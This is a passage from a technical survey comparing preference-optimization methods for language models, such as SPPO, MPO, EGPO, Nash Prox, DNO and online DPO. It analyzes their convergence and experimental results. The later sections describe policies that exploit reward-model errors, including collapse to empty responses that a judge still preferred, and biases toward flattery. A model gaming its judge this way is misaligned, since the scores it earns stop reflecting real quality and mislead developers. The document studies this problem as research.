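RSPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, adds such a penalty to the SPPO loss. They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game if the penalty curves strongly enough and η is no larger than the penalty's weight. In their best Mistral run, the two parts of the penalty had weights of 0.1 and 0.5. They say the penalty can be added without changing SPPO's other settings, but those include η = 1,000, which would be too large for the theorem to apply.

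The gain depended heavily on the choice of penalty. After three rounds, penalizing both directions of the KL divergence raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval nearly seven points above SPPO's. Penalizing KL(π‖π_ref) alone raised it by 5.7 points, and a chi-square penalty by only 1.4. Tang and colleagues credit the reference policy with steadying training when PairRM's judgements are wrong, which can help even when preferences contain no cycles.

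### A reference that moves

The procedure that Wang and colleagues analyze in theory removes the bias by finding the equilibrium of the penalized game, making that policy the new reference, and repeating. They prove that each new equilibrium is closer to that of the original game and that the sequence converges to it, but they don't bound the number of repetitions needed. In the cyclic example with β = 0.1, the KL divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.012 after the first game and to about 0.002 after the second. *COMAL* (2024) uses the same idea as a framework around existing preference methods and also proves that the last policy converges to the original equilibrium.

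This theory needs an opponent that changes along with the policy. In MPO, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues ran on language models, the opponent and the reference are both frozen during each round as copies of the policy from the end of the previous round. With a frozen opponent, exact training gives SPPO's update, with an η that grows during the round up to 1/α, where α is the penalty's weight. The divergence proof therefore applies to MPO too, and its policy would circle outward in the cyclic example.

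MPO nevertheless improved the models. The group trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers and scored them with a separate cost model, where lower is safer. On one set of prompts, the score fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over three rounds. A run on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.18. GPT-4o compared the final model with the SFT model, preferring the final model in 79.5% of comparisons and the SFT model in 9.6%. General abilities improved only slightly, with four rounds raising Llama-3-8B's average on six difficult benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95.

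Keeping the reference fixed throughout training gave worse results, which Wang and colleagues read as support for their theory. But a fixed reference also limits how far a model can move from its starting point. If the SFT model often gives unsafe answers, moving further from it helps whether or not there is an equilibrium nearby.

### Looking one step ahead

The plain update circles the equilibrium because it responds to the opponent's current policy, which is about to change. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) first computes a trial step and measures each response's win rate against the resulting trial policy. It then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates to take the real step.

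In the cyclic example, the trial policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.519, 0.265 and 0.216. Against this policy, they win 52%, 38% and 60% of the time. Even without a penalty, updating the original policy with these win rates lowers the KL divergence from 0.070 to 0.067, whereas the plain update raised it to 0.073.

For EGPO, Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy's distance to the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a floor set by the noise in the estimated win rates. If updates are exact and the penalty is weak enough, the last policy also comes within ε of the original equilibrium after a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε. However, the proof requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With three responses and β = 0.1, this limit is 0.14, but with the 10⁵¹¹ possible 100-token sequences in Llama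 3's vocabulary, it is practically zero.

The group trained Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over a safety dataset, with another Gemma model supplying the preferences, and kept each method's two best checkpoints. EGPO's checkpoints beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70% to 72% for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO between 50.6% and 53.1% of the time. The model that supplied the training preferences also judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure how well each method optimized its objective, not what people would prefer. EGPO's best checkpoints came from passes 5 and 8, so the experiment doesn't show that its last policy was its best.

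### A second, slower anchor

Most of these proofs treat the probability of each response as a separate adjustable number. In a neural network, changing one response's probability changes others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* analyses this harder case, under conditions on how smoothly the network's outputs depend on its parameters. For simple self-play, which is the same as online IPO, it proves convergence only if the penalty is strong enough. The paper leaves open whether simple self-play would also converge with a weaker penalty.

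The proposed remedy, the proximal point method, keeps the penalty for moving away from the fixed reference and adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The stronger total penalty stabilizes each stage. Because the recent version is updated as the policy changes, the method still aims at the equilibrium set by the original penalty. The last policy converges to it with high probability, even when the original penalty is weak. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the network's parameters in place of the recent policy. Its loss resembles IPO's, except that each response's log-ratio blends the ratios to the fixed reference and to the running average.

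In small synthetic games with cyclic preferences, Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium. The other methods didn't approach it steadily, and EGPO's look-ahead step wasn't enough to stabilize training once a neural network represented the policy. In a separate experiment, Gemma-3-4B was trained on general prompts, and a larger, separate model judged the answers. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% (each ±1.7 points). This comparison left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available code would have needed on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

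### Playing the average

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that any method whose average policy converges can be turned into one whose last policy converges. Each player keeps running the original method in private but plays the average of its private policies so far. The original method needs win rates against the opponent's current private policy, but the player faces only the opponent's average. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities, the player can calculate the missing win rates from those against the averages. In the cyclic example, A wins 54.0% of the time against the first private policy and 53.0% against the average of the first two, so its win rate against the second must be 2 × 53.0 − 54.0 = 52.0%.

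Applying this to an improved version of multiplicative weights gives an error proportional to log(n)/T after every round T, without a penalty or a reference policy. Playing the average is difficult for a language model because averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their response probabilities. A developer could instead run SFT on responses sampled from all the policies, since SFT matches the distribution of its data, but that would add a training stage and its errors to every round. Cai and colleagues prove their results for games with a short list of actions and don't test language models.

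### Finding the equilibrium without retraining

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, September 2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares every pair. The software computes the equilibrium of this small game, which gives each response a probability, and draws the answer from those probabilities. The algorithm Best-of-Nash solves for the equilibrium exactly by linear programming. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, uses self-play and returns the average iterate, which is easy to compute here because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

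Hosseini and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, using 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 SFT model. A language model compared the answers with reference answers, and ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model alone | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
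| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, both did about as well as a DPO version of the same model. The gains are large even allowing for the standard error, which is up to 5 points with 100 prompts. But computing the equilibrium may contribute little to them. If one of the 64 responses beats all the others, the equilibrium is that response, and any sensible way of picking the best would find it.

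The theory guarantees that the duality gap, which is twice the best opponent's margin above 50%, is at most three times the preference model's typical error multiplied by a coverage factor. The group proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. But the coverage factor is one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. It is 5 in the running example but more than 10⁷⁷ if one possible response has a log-probability of −178, so the bound is useless for ordinary text. The group also notes that the method can't produce good answers that the base model almost never writes.

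### Do language models go in circles?

Circling appears in small games. Wang and colleagues show that standard reinforcement learning methods fail to settle in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and progress was unsteady in the Nash Prox experiments on synthetic games. There is no comparable evidence for language models. SPPO and RSPO ran for three rounds and MPO for three or four, while a full circle in the cyclic example takes 28 rounds at η = 1. Real updates are too inexact for a direct comparison, but these runs may be too short for circling to matter.

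Comparisons between trained models also show no cycles. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. They describe their preference model as non-transitive for this reason, but both methods beat the reference, so the results don't form a cycle. A single score per model might not fit all the win percentages, but their checkpoints still form a consistent ranking, with EGPO first and MPO second. The four models in the Nash Prox comparison and the SPPO models under PairRM also form consistent rankings, although averaging over prompts can hide cycles within single prompts.

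The nine-round SPPO run, which peaked in round 3, is the best candidate for circling, though Tang and colleagues suspect over-optimization instead. PairRM's rankings of the policy's successive versions could help distinguish the two explanations. If the policy were circling, PairRM should eventually rank an earlier version above the latest one. If training were exploiting PairRM's errors, PairRM should keep ranking the latest version highest while other judges did not. The AlpacaEval scores come from another judge, so they fit both explanations.

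The benchmark gains are also hard to attribute to better convergence. These experiments compare models with a few chosen opponents, but distance from equilibrium depends on the best possible opponent. A more direct test would freeze the final policy and train a new model to beat it. The results don't closely match the theory, either. Online DPO isn't designed to find an equilibrium and diverged in the synthetic game, yet with Gemma-3-4B it beat online IPO 52.8% of the time. The penalties and moving references that help in practice also control how far and how fast a model changes, which matters for any method that trains against an imperfect judge.

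## Do the gains come from the loss or from fresh data?

SPPO and PPO each differ from the original DPO in their loss and in their data, which consists of responses that the policy has just written. Either difference could explain why one of them does better or worse than DPO. To separate the two, an experiment has to change one and keep the other fixed. Wu and colleagues did this by comparing SPPO with a version of DPO that also used fresh responses.

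Under ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF would reach the same policy wherever the responses came from. Any gap between them must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

### Offline, iterative and online DPO

The DPO loss works with any preference pairs, so developers can keep the loss and change where the pairs come from. Offline DPO, the original method, uses a fixed dataset.

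*Iterative DPO* works in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. The next round usually uses new prompts, and the updated policy often becomes the new reference.

*Online DPO* generates new data at every training step. Two responses to each prompt in the batch are sampled from the policy, a judge picks the better one, and one DPO step updates the policy. The reference policy normally stays fixed.

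| Method | Source of the responses | Usual source of the labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | SFT model or other models | People or a stronger model | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | Policy at the start of the round | Preference or reward model | DPO |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Preference or reward model | DPO |
| PPO and GRPO | Current policy | Reward model | Policy gradient |

Responses generated during training need new preference labels, and people rarely have time to supply them, so a model usually does. Switching from offline to online DPO therefore usually changes the source of the labels as well as the responses. The loss is the main difference between online DPO and PPO when both use the same reward model.

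### Comparisons from 2024 and 2025

The first large comparisons were between PPO and offline DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested both on tasks ranging from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better in every case. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general domains, while better preference data added up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness. Neither study shows whether PPO's advantage came from its loss or from its fresh responses.

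In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies online and offline with the same losses. Online training did clearly better with several kinds of loss, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two given responses people prefer, but worse at writing good responses.

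*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline training, fully online training and a "semi-online" version, in which the program that generates responses receives the updated policy only periodically. The tasks were mathematics problems with checkable answers and general instructions, where a reward model scored the responses. Semi-online training did about as well as fully online training, and both did much better than offline training. DPO and GRPO also performed similarly when both used fresh responses. These results suggest that fresh data matters more than the choice of loss, and that iterative DPO and SPPO lose little by refreshing their data only occasionally.

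### Fresh responses or a separate judge?

Part of iterative DPO's advantage may have a different cause. Labelling new responses with a preference model helps even when that model was trained on the same pairs that offline DPO uses, although the model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) propose that a separate preference model extracts this information better than DPO's implicit reward does.

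The experiment used 4,700 dialogue prompts and Pythia-2.8B. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, labelled the original pairs and scored the final policies. The preference model for iterative DPO had the same size, starting point and training pairs as the policy. In each of three rounds, the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts.

Two more methods help separate the causes. One is iterative DPO that ranks new responses with the policy's implicit reward instead of a separate preference model. The other, DP3O, stays offline but first trains a preference model, then replaces each win-or-lose label with a mixture of that label and the model's predicted probability. The table gives each method's win rate, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

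| Data | No separate preference model | Separate model, win-or-lose labels | Separate model, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 63.3% (DPO) | – | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| Iterative | 66.8% | 72.7% (iterative DPO) | 74.3% |

Fresh responses added 3.5 points without a separate preference model and 6.3 points with its probabilities. The preference model added 4.7 points offline and 5.9 to 7.5 points in iterative training. Both therefore helped, the preference model somewhat more. Iterative DPO took more than two rounds to overtake offline DPO. Its win rate was 41.2% after one round and 61.8% after two.

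Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the implicit reward to overfitting. In a test with Pythia-1.4B, they picked the winner of every training pair at random. DPO's training loss fell close to zero, so it had memorized the random labels, while the separate preference model's loss stayed near that of random guessing. DPO can adjust the probability of every token in a response, whereas the preference model reduces the response to one number. The difference probably depends on the training budget, since reward models can memorize too, as InstructGPT's did at first.

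The set-up favored a separate preference model, because the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The benefit was also smaller at larger scale. On UltraFeedback, DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval exceeded DPO's by 2.5 points for Mistral 7B and 1.1 points for Llama 3 8B. The DPO scores came from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up could account for some of the gap.

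### Why DPO can rank well and write badly

Two years after Tang, Guo and colleagues contrasted ranking with writing, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Ultra-DPO* that DPO can keep improving a model's ranking after its writing starts to get worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. As the policy moved away from the reference, DPO became steadily more accurate at picking the preferred response in pairs it hadn't seen, but its win rate against the reference policy rose at first and then fell. With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range they tested.

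The earlier example of likelihood displacement shows how this can happen. The policy correctly ranked C above B, but it answered A, the worst response, 91% of the time. Accuracy on pairs depends only on the gap between the two given responses, so it doesn't measure how much probability goes to other responses, which also affects the win rate. Sampling from the policy would reveal the problem immediately.

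When the policy stayed close to the reference, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same KL divergence. DPO learns directly from human labels, whereas GRPO relies on a reward model's estimates of them. Offline data seems to work well until the policy has moved too far from it.

### The same losses, offline and online

He, Guo and colleagues also ran the DPO, IPO and SimPO losses both offline and online. SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token. The online versions used the same kind of trained reward model as PPO and GRPO. They tuned each method and used GPT-5.2 to compare the resulting models with the SFT model. The second pair of columns gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback.

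| Loss | Dialogue, offline | Dialogue, online | AlpacaEval, offline | AlpacaEval, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| PPO | – | 80.9% | – | 72.8% |
| GRPO | – | 81.6% | – | 73.3% |

With all three losses, fresh responses lowered the win rate slightly on dialogue and raised it slightly on AlpacaEval. Most of these differences are within the noise. The standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.5 points, and PPO's results on dialogue had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. On AlpacaEval, changing the loss from DPO to IPO made more difference than changing the data, adding 3.7 points offline and 5.3 online.

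The answer also depends on the evaluator. When a separate reward model scored the same dialogue responses, online training scored higher with all three losses. Training against one reward model may produce habits that another reward model rates highly but GPT-5.2 does not.

On dialogue, the choice of loss barely mattered once the data and the judge were the same. When the group varied the strength of the KL penalty, the online preference methods and the reinforcement learning methods produced almost the same curve of reward against KL divergence. This is consistent with the theory in an idealized limit. If the policy samples every response it can produce and every pair counts equally, the objective that the group attributes to online DPO becomes the RLHF objective.

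At high KL divergence, the online policies picked the human-preferred response in less than half of held-out pairs. He, Guo and colleagues read this as a sign that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They may be right, but low accuracy alone doesn't show this, because Tang, Guo and colleagues had already found that online policies rank pairs poorly even when they generate good responses.

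Their own method, Ultra-DPO, keeps the human comparisons and adds a small term computed on fresh responses. This term uses the policy's implicit reward as the score, so it needs no reward model. Its average gradient is

λ × (β₁ − β₂) × average over y from π of [log-ratio × ∇ log π(y|x)],

where β₁ and β₂ are the KL weights of the two parts and λ sets the size of the extra term. The average in this formula is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). With β₁ larger than β₂, the term therefore rewards the policy for moving further from the reference, which amplifies whatever the human comparisons have already taught it.

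Adding the term with λ = 0.03 raised the win rate on dialogue from 83.1% to 87.8%. But the amplification is risky. At λ = 0.05 the win rate peaked at 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at λ = 0.1 it ended at 2.2%. The implicit reward's labels matched GPT-5.2's on only 54% to 60% of fresh pairs, so the fresh responses helped even though their labels were little better than chance. The human comparisons supplied most of the gradient.

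### Why do the studies disagree?

Zhang and colleagues measured an advantage of more than nine points for iterative DPO over offline DPO, while He, Guo and colleagues found no consistent advantage for online DPO. Several differences in design could explain this:

- *Evaluation.* Zhang and colleagues scored the policies with the reward model that had produced the training labels. GPT-5.2 had no part in training the policies of He, Guo and colleagues.
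- *Tuning.* The first group used one learning rate and one β for all policies. The second searched for good values for each method, which makes offline DPO harder to beat.
- *Pairs.* Iterative DPO trained on the best and worst of eight responses, which usually differ more in quality than the two random responses in online DPO.
- *Amount of data.* With only 4,700 prompts, DPO's tendency to overfit matters more than it does with a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons.

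Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues found a large advantage for online training on tasks that included mathematics problems, where a program can check every fresh answer. A reward model trained on human preferences makes more mistakes, and fresh data helps less if the labels are wrong.

The experiments with noisy labels support this last explanation. Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the original pairs, and iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, offline DPO scored 37.6%, while iterative DPO scored 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third, as each round trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes.

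### When the judge is weak

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found even worse failures in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a study of online DPO with real judges. They trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small, older reward model to GPT-5. They tracked the win rate according to the judge and the average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

With the weak judge, a model could win more than 90% of comparisons while its benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points. When asked what naphthalene does, one Llama model replied with a remark about an election. In another run, with a reward model built for safety, Gemma-2B's responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The reward model still preferred these empty responses to the SFT model's responses more than 70% of the time. With a strong reward model or GPT-5-mini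 as the judge, benchmark accuracy in the harmlessness runs hardly changed.

Oh and colleagues mainly tested whether developers should choose carefully which fresh pairs to label. They compared random choice with active selection, which favors prompts where the policy is uncertain and pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. Active selection gave no consistent improvement. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones, and with the strong reward model the two methods did about equally well. The clearest benefit of active selection was preventing some of the collapses under weak judges. The researchers suggest that random pairs are good enough because a policy's own responses are already very relevant training data. They did no offline runs, so their results can't show whether the same weak judges would do less damage with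 a fixed dataset.

### Fresh responses and a moving reference

Iterative methods often refresh the reference policy along with the responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, separate the effects of these two changes mathematically, using IPO because its exact solution is simple. In the notation used here, one round of exact training gives

log π_next(y) = m × log π_t(y) + (1 − m) × log π_ref(y) + P(y beats μ)/β + constant.

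The number m measures how far the reference has moved, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for the previous round's policy. The comparison responses come from μ, where a share f of the responses are fresh and the rest come from a fixed source. Offline IPO has m = 0 and f = 0, while SPPO's exact update has m = 1 and f = 1.

Fresh responses can correct a ranking that offline data gets wrong. Suppose C beats both A and B 55% of the time, and B beats A 95% of the time. If a third of the comparison responses are A, B has a higher average win rate than C because it beats A so often. IPO then gives B more probability than C, assuming a reference policy that treats them equally. Once A makes up less than 11% of the responses, C moves ahead. A policy that improves stops writing A, so its fresh responses shift the comparisons towards B against C. The group proves that no fixed sampling distribution puts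 the overall winner first for every set of preferences, but that each set has some distribution that does.

Refreshing can also prevent training from settling. In a cycle where each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and the fixed reference and the fixed source are both uniform, the equilibrium is unstable if

m² + a²f²/(3β²) > 1.

In the 90% cycle, a is 0.4. If the reference moves all the way each round, any share of fresh responses makes the policy circle outward, as SPPO's exact update does. With a fixed reference, the policy can settle if β is 0.1 and less than 43% of the responses are fresh, or if β is above 0.23, even when all of them are fresh.

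When preferences are consistent and grow stronger with distance in the ranking, a fully moving reference leads the policy to give the top-ranked response every time. Chen, He and colleagues call this "collapse". It is also the equilibrium of the preference game, so whether it is a failure depends on how much a developer values variety.

Their experiments applied the formula to preferences among four responses and didn't train any language models. They derived the preferences from human ratings, choosing a rating criterion at random for each pair, which makes cycles more likely. Even so, the final set contained only 118 cyclic cases, compared with 4,924 consistent ones.

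### Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) shows how closely an equilibrium method can resemble iterative DPO in practice. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) designed it to approximate the same exact update as SPPO, in which each response's probability grows with its win rate against the current policy. SPPO fits each log-ratio to its own target, while DNO works with pairs. It trains the policy so that

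σ(β × log-ratio of y₁ − β × log-ratio of y₂) matches σ(win rate of y₁ − win rate of y₂).

In the 90% cycle, C wins 58% of the time against the starting policy and B wins 38%. With β = 1, DNO's target log-ratio gap is 0.20, the same as the gap between SPPO's targets. DPO would keep widening the gap if given only the label that C won.

The practical version replaces this soft target with a win-or-lose label. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the soft target can't exceed σ(1), or 73%. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues multiply the win rates and β by the same constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but brings the target for clear winners close to 100%. With a factor of 5, a win-rate difference of 0.8 gives a target of 98%. They keep only pairs with a large difference in quality, so the loss is approximately the DPO loss.

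The version that developers run is iterative DPO with carefully chosen pairs, and as with SPPO, the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. In each round, the policy writes several responses and a stronger "teacher" model adds one. A language model scores them all, and the policy trains on pairs whose scores differ enough, along with some pairs from earlier rounds. In the largest original run, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, which had also supplied the teacher responses and the scores.

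In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version from its description. They used about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, a different third in each of three rounds, with GPT-4o as the teacher. GPT-4o scored five student responses and its own response from 0 to 6. A winning response needed at least 5 points and a lead of 2, or a lead of 1 when a student response beat the teacher's.

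Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and then 45.3%. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, though its responses became more than five times as long. Offline DPO brought Llama to only 37.0%, but it used older responses and ratings, so the two methods differ in teacher as well as training schedule. Running offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round would isolate the value of fresh responses in later rounds. Tsai and colleagues recommend this test but didn't run it.

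They did remove parts of the method in separate runs with Llama:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's response won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

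Each change lowered the length-corrected score by 6 to 9 points. The version without earlier pairs had started from an SFT model, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from the same model.

The version that always counts the teacher's response as the winner applies SPIN's rule to GPT-4o's responses, and it lost 8.7 points. In the first round of the main run, this rule would rarely have been wrong, since the teacher won 25,093 of the selected pairs against the student and lost 2,373. By the third round, the teacher won 6,057 and lost 7,602, so the rule would have trained the model away from many of its best answers. This is the ceiling that SPIN's theory predicts, although the experiment didn't use SPIN's original data.

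Three of the four changes moved the plain win rates by less than a point, so nearly all of those drops appear only after the length correction. The full method also produced the longest responses, and Tsai and colleagues didn't check whether the correction is reliable at such lengths.

The amount of fresh data made little difference. Sampling one response per prompt instead of seven cut the number of pairs from about 69,000 to 6,700, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% at every sample size tested. In another series, requiring a larger gap in scores cut the number of pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, and the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. These results, like those of Oh and colleagues, suggest that developers gain little from collecting more fresh pairs or selecting them by score gap. The source of the responses, and which of them could count as winners,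 seemed to matter more.

Every result comes from a single run. GPT-4o served as teacher, judge and opponent, so some of the gain may reflect its bias toward its own style. The group also ran SPPO and online DPO, which finished at 31.3% and 29.9%, slightly below the untrained Llama model. They draw no conclusion about either method because they tuned only the learning rate and tried just two values. In their experiments, switching between those two values changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, about as much as removing any part of DNO.

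## How does self-play differ from RLHF with a reward model?

Self-play and RLHF can both train a policy on responses it has just generated, as PPO, iterative DPO, SPIN and SPPO all do. The methods differ in who or what judges the responses, the policy's training objective, the reference policy it is kept close to, and when people stop contributing judgements.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own responses instead of using an outside judge, and then trained it on those scores.

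| Method | Judge during training | What the policy aims for | Reference policy | People's last contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Reward model | A high score on a fixed scale | Fixed | Comparisons that train the reward model |
| DPO | None; uses recorded labels | The same optimum as RLHF | Fixed | Comparisons in the dataset |
| SPIN | None; the demonstration always wins | The distribution of the demonstrations | Previous round's policy | Demonstrations |
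| SPPO | Preference model | A high win rate against the previous round's policy | Previous round's policy | Comparisons that train the preference model |
| Self-rewarding | The model itself | A high score from itself | Usually the previous round's policy | Demonstrations and rankings for the first round |

A stronger model can replace the people in the last column, as it did in SPIN's experiments. In their basic form, none of these methods uses human judgments of the responses that the policy generates during training. Christiano and colleagues kept people judging throughout training, and developers can do the same, or bring people back between rounds, with either PPO or SPPO.

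### Two meanings of "self-play"

In SPIN, the model plays against its earlier self without a judge. All information about quality comes from the demonstrations, so they limit how good the model can become.

SPPO compares responses using PairRM, a model trained on human preferences before SPPO training begins. Wu and colleagues present their method as an alternative to reward models, but also write that it needs no strong outside supervision "besides a small-sized reward model". SPPO works without a reward model only in the narrow sense that PairRM compares two responses instead of scoring one. Averaging these comparisons gives each response a single number, which the loss uses much as a policy gradient uses a reward.

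Comparing responses directly may still be worthwhile. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Munos and colleagues that a model trained to predict comparisons was more accurate than one that predicted them from Bradley–Terry scores. That would be an advantage of the judge, and PPO could share it by using the judge's win rates as rewards.

### What the opponent adds

Within one round, SPPO is RLHF with a fixed win rate as the reward. It differs from RLHF between rounds, because the opponent changes and this changes the win rates.

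The running example shows when this matters. The table gives each response's win rate against the starting policy and a later policy. The starting policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the later policy produces them with probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

| Preferences | Opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, scores 0, 1 and 2 | Starting policy | 35% | 57% | 76% |
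| Bradley–Terry, scores 0, 1 and 2 | Later policy | 16% | 32% | 55% |
| 90% cycle | Starting policy | 54% | 38% | 58% |
| 90% cycle | Later policy | 24% | 80% | 45% |

When a single set of scores fits the preferences, C ranks above B and B above A against any opponent. In the cyclic example, B moves from last place to first as the opponent changes. A changing opponent can therefore alter the ranking only if no single set of scores fits the preferences. SPPO's experiments gave no evidence that such cases were important.

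The opponent also changes the strength of the training signal. In the Bradley–Terry rows, C's win rate falls from 26 points above 50% to 5 points above as C becomes the policy's usual answer. But GRPO gets a similar effect with a reward model by subtracting the group's average score. On the original scores, C's lead over the policy's average falls from 1.30 to 0.24.

### Can a policy exploit the judge?

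Self-play does not protect SPPO from PairRM's mistakes. If PairRM wrongly rates responses with some trait higher, a policy that produces more of them beats its predecessor, and the next round starts from that policy.

This is over-optimization, the problem that RLHF's KL penalty should limit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it with a simulation. One reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for people, and its labels trained a second "proxy" model. They optimized policies against the proxy and tracked the gold score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

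gold score = d × (a − b × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. With a = 1 and b = 1/3, for example, the gold score is 1.95 at a KL divergence of 10 and peaks at 2.46 when the divergence reaches 55. It drops to 1.65 at 200 and to zero at about 400.

In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve its gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimization than smaller ones and over-optimized by about the same amount.

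How far can a policy safely go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of comparisons behind the judge. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

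where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p is relevant, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. If p is 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. A KL divergence above 13 then cannot raise the limit, even with the larger dataset.

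To test this, the group used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained much smaller proxies on them. In the main test, they used the proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. They didn't train a policy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test can't distinguish the two formulas. It rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80%.

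The bound is relevant to self-play because it holds however the policy uses the comparisons. SPPO generates new comparisons every round, but they all come from the same frozen PairRM, so the number of human comparisons behind them stays constant while the policy can keep moving further from its starting point. The exact limit shouldn't be taken literally, because the theoretical model behind it assumes that a comparison provides no information about responses outside the dataset. Real judges generalize, and they get some information about quality from pre-training before they see any comparisons.

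### What judges get wrong

Current reward models have flaws that a policy can exploit. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also discovered biases toward the style of particular language models and toward answers in a certain position. A simple correction inside the network reduced some of these biases but not others.

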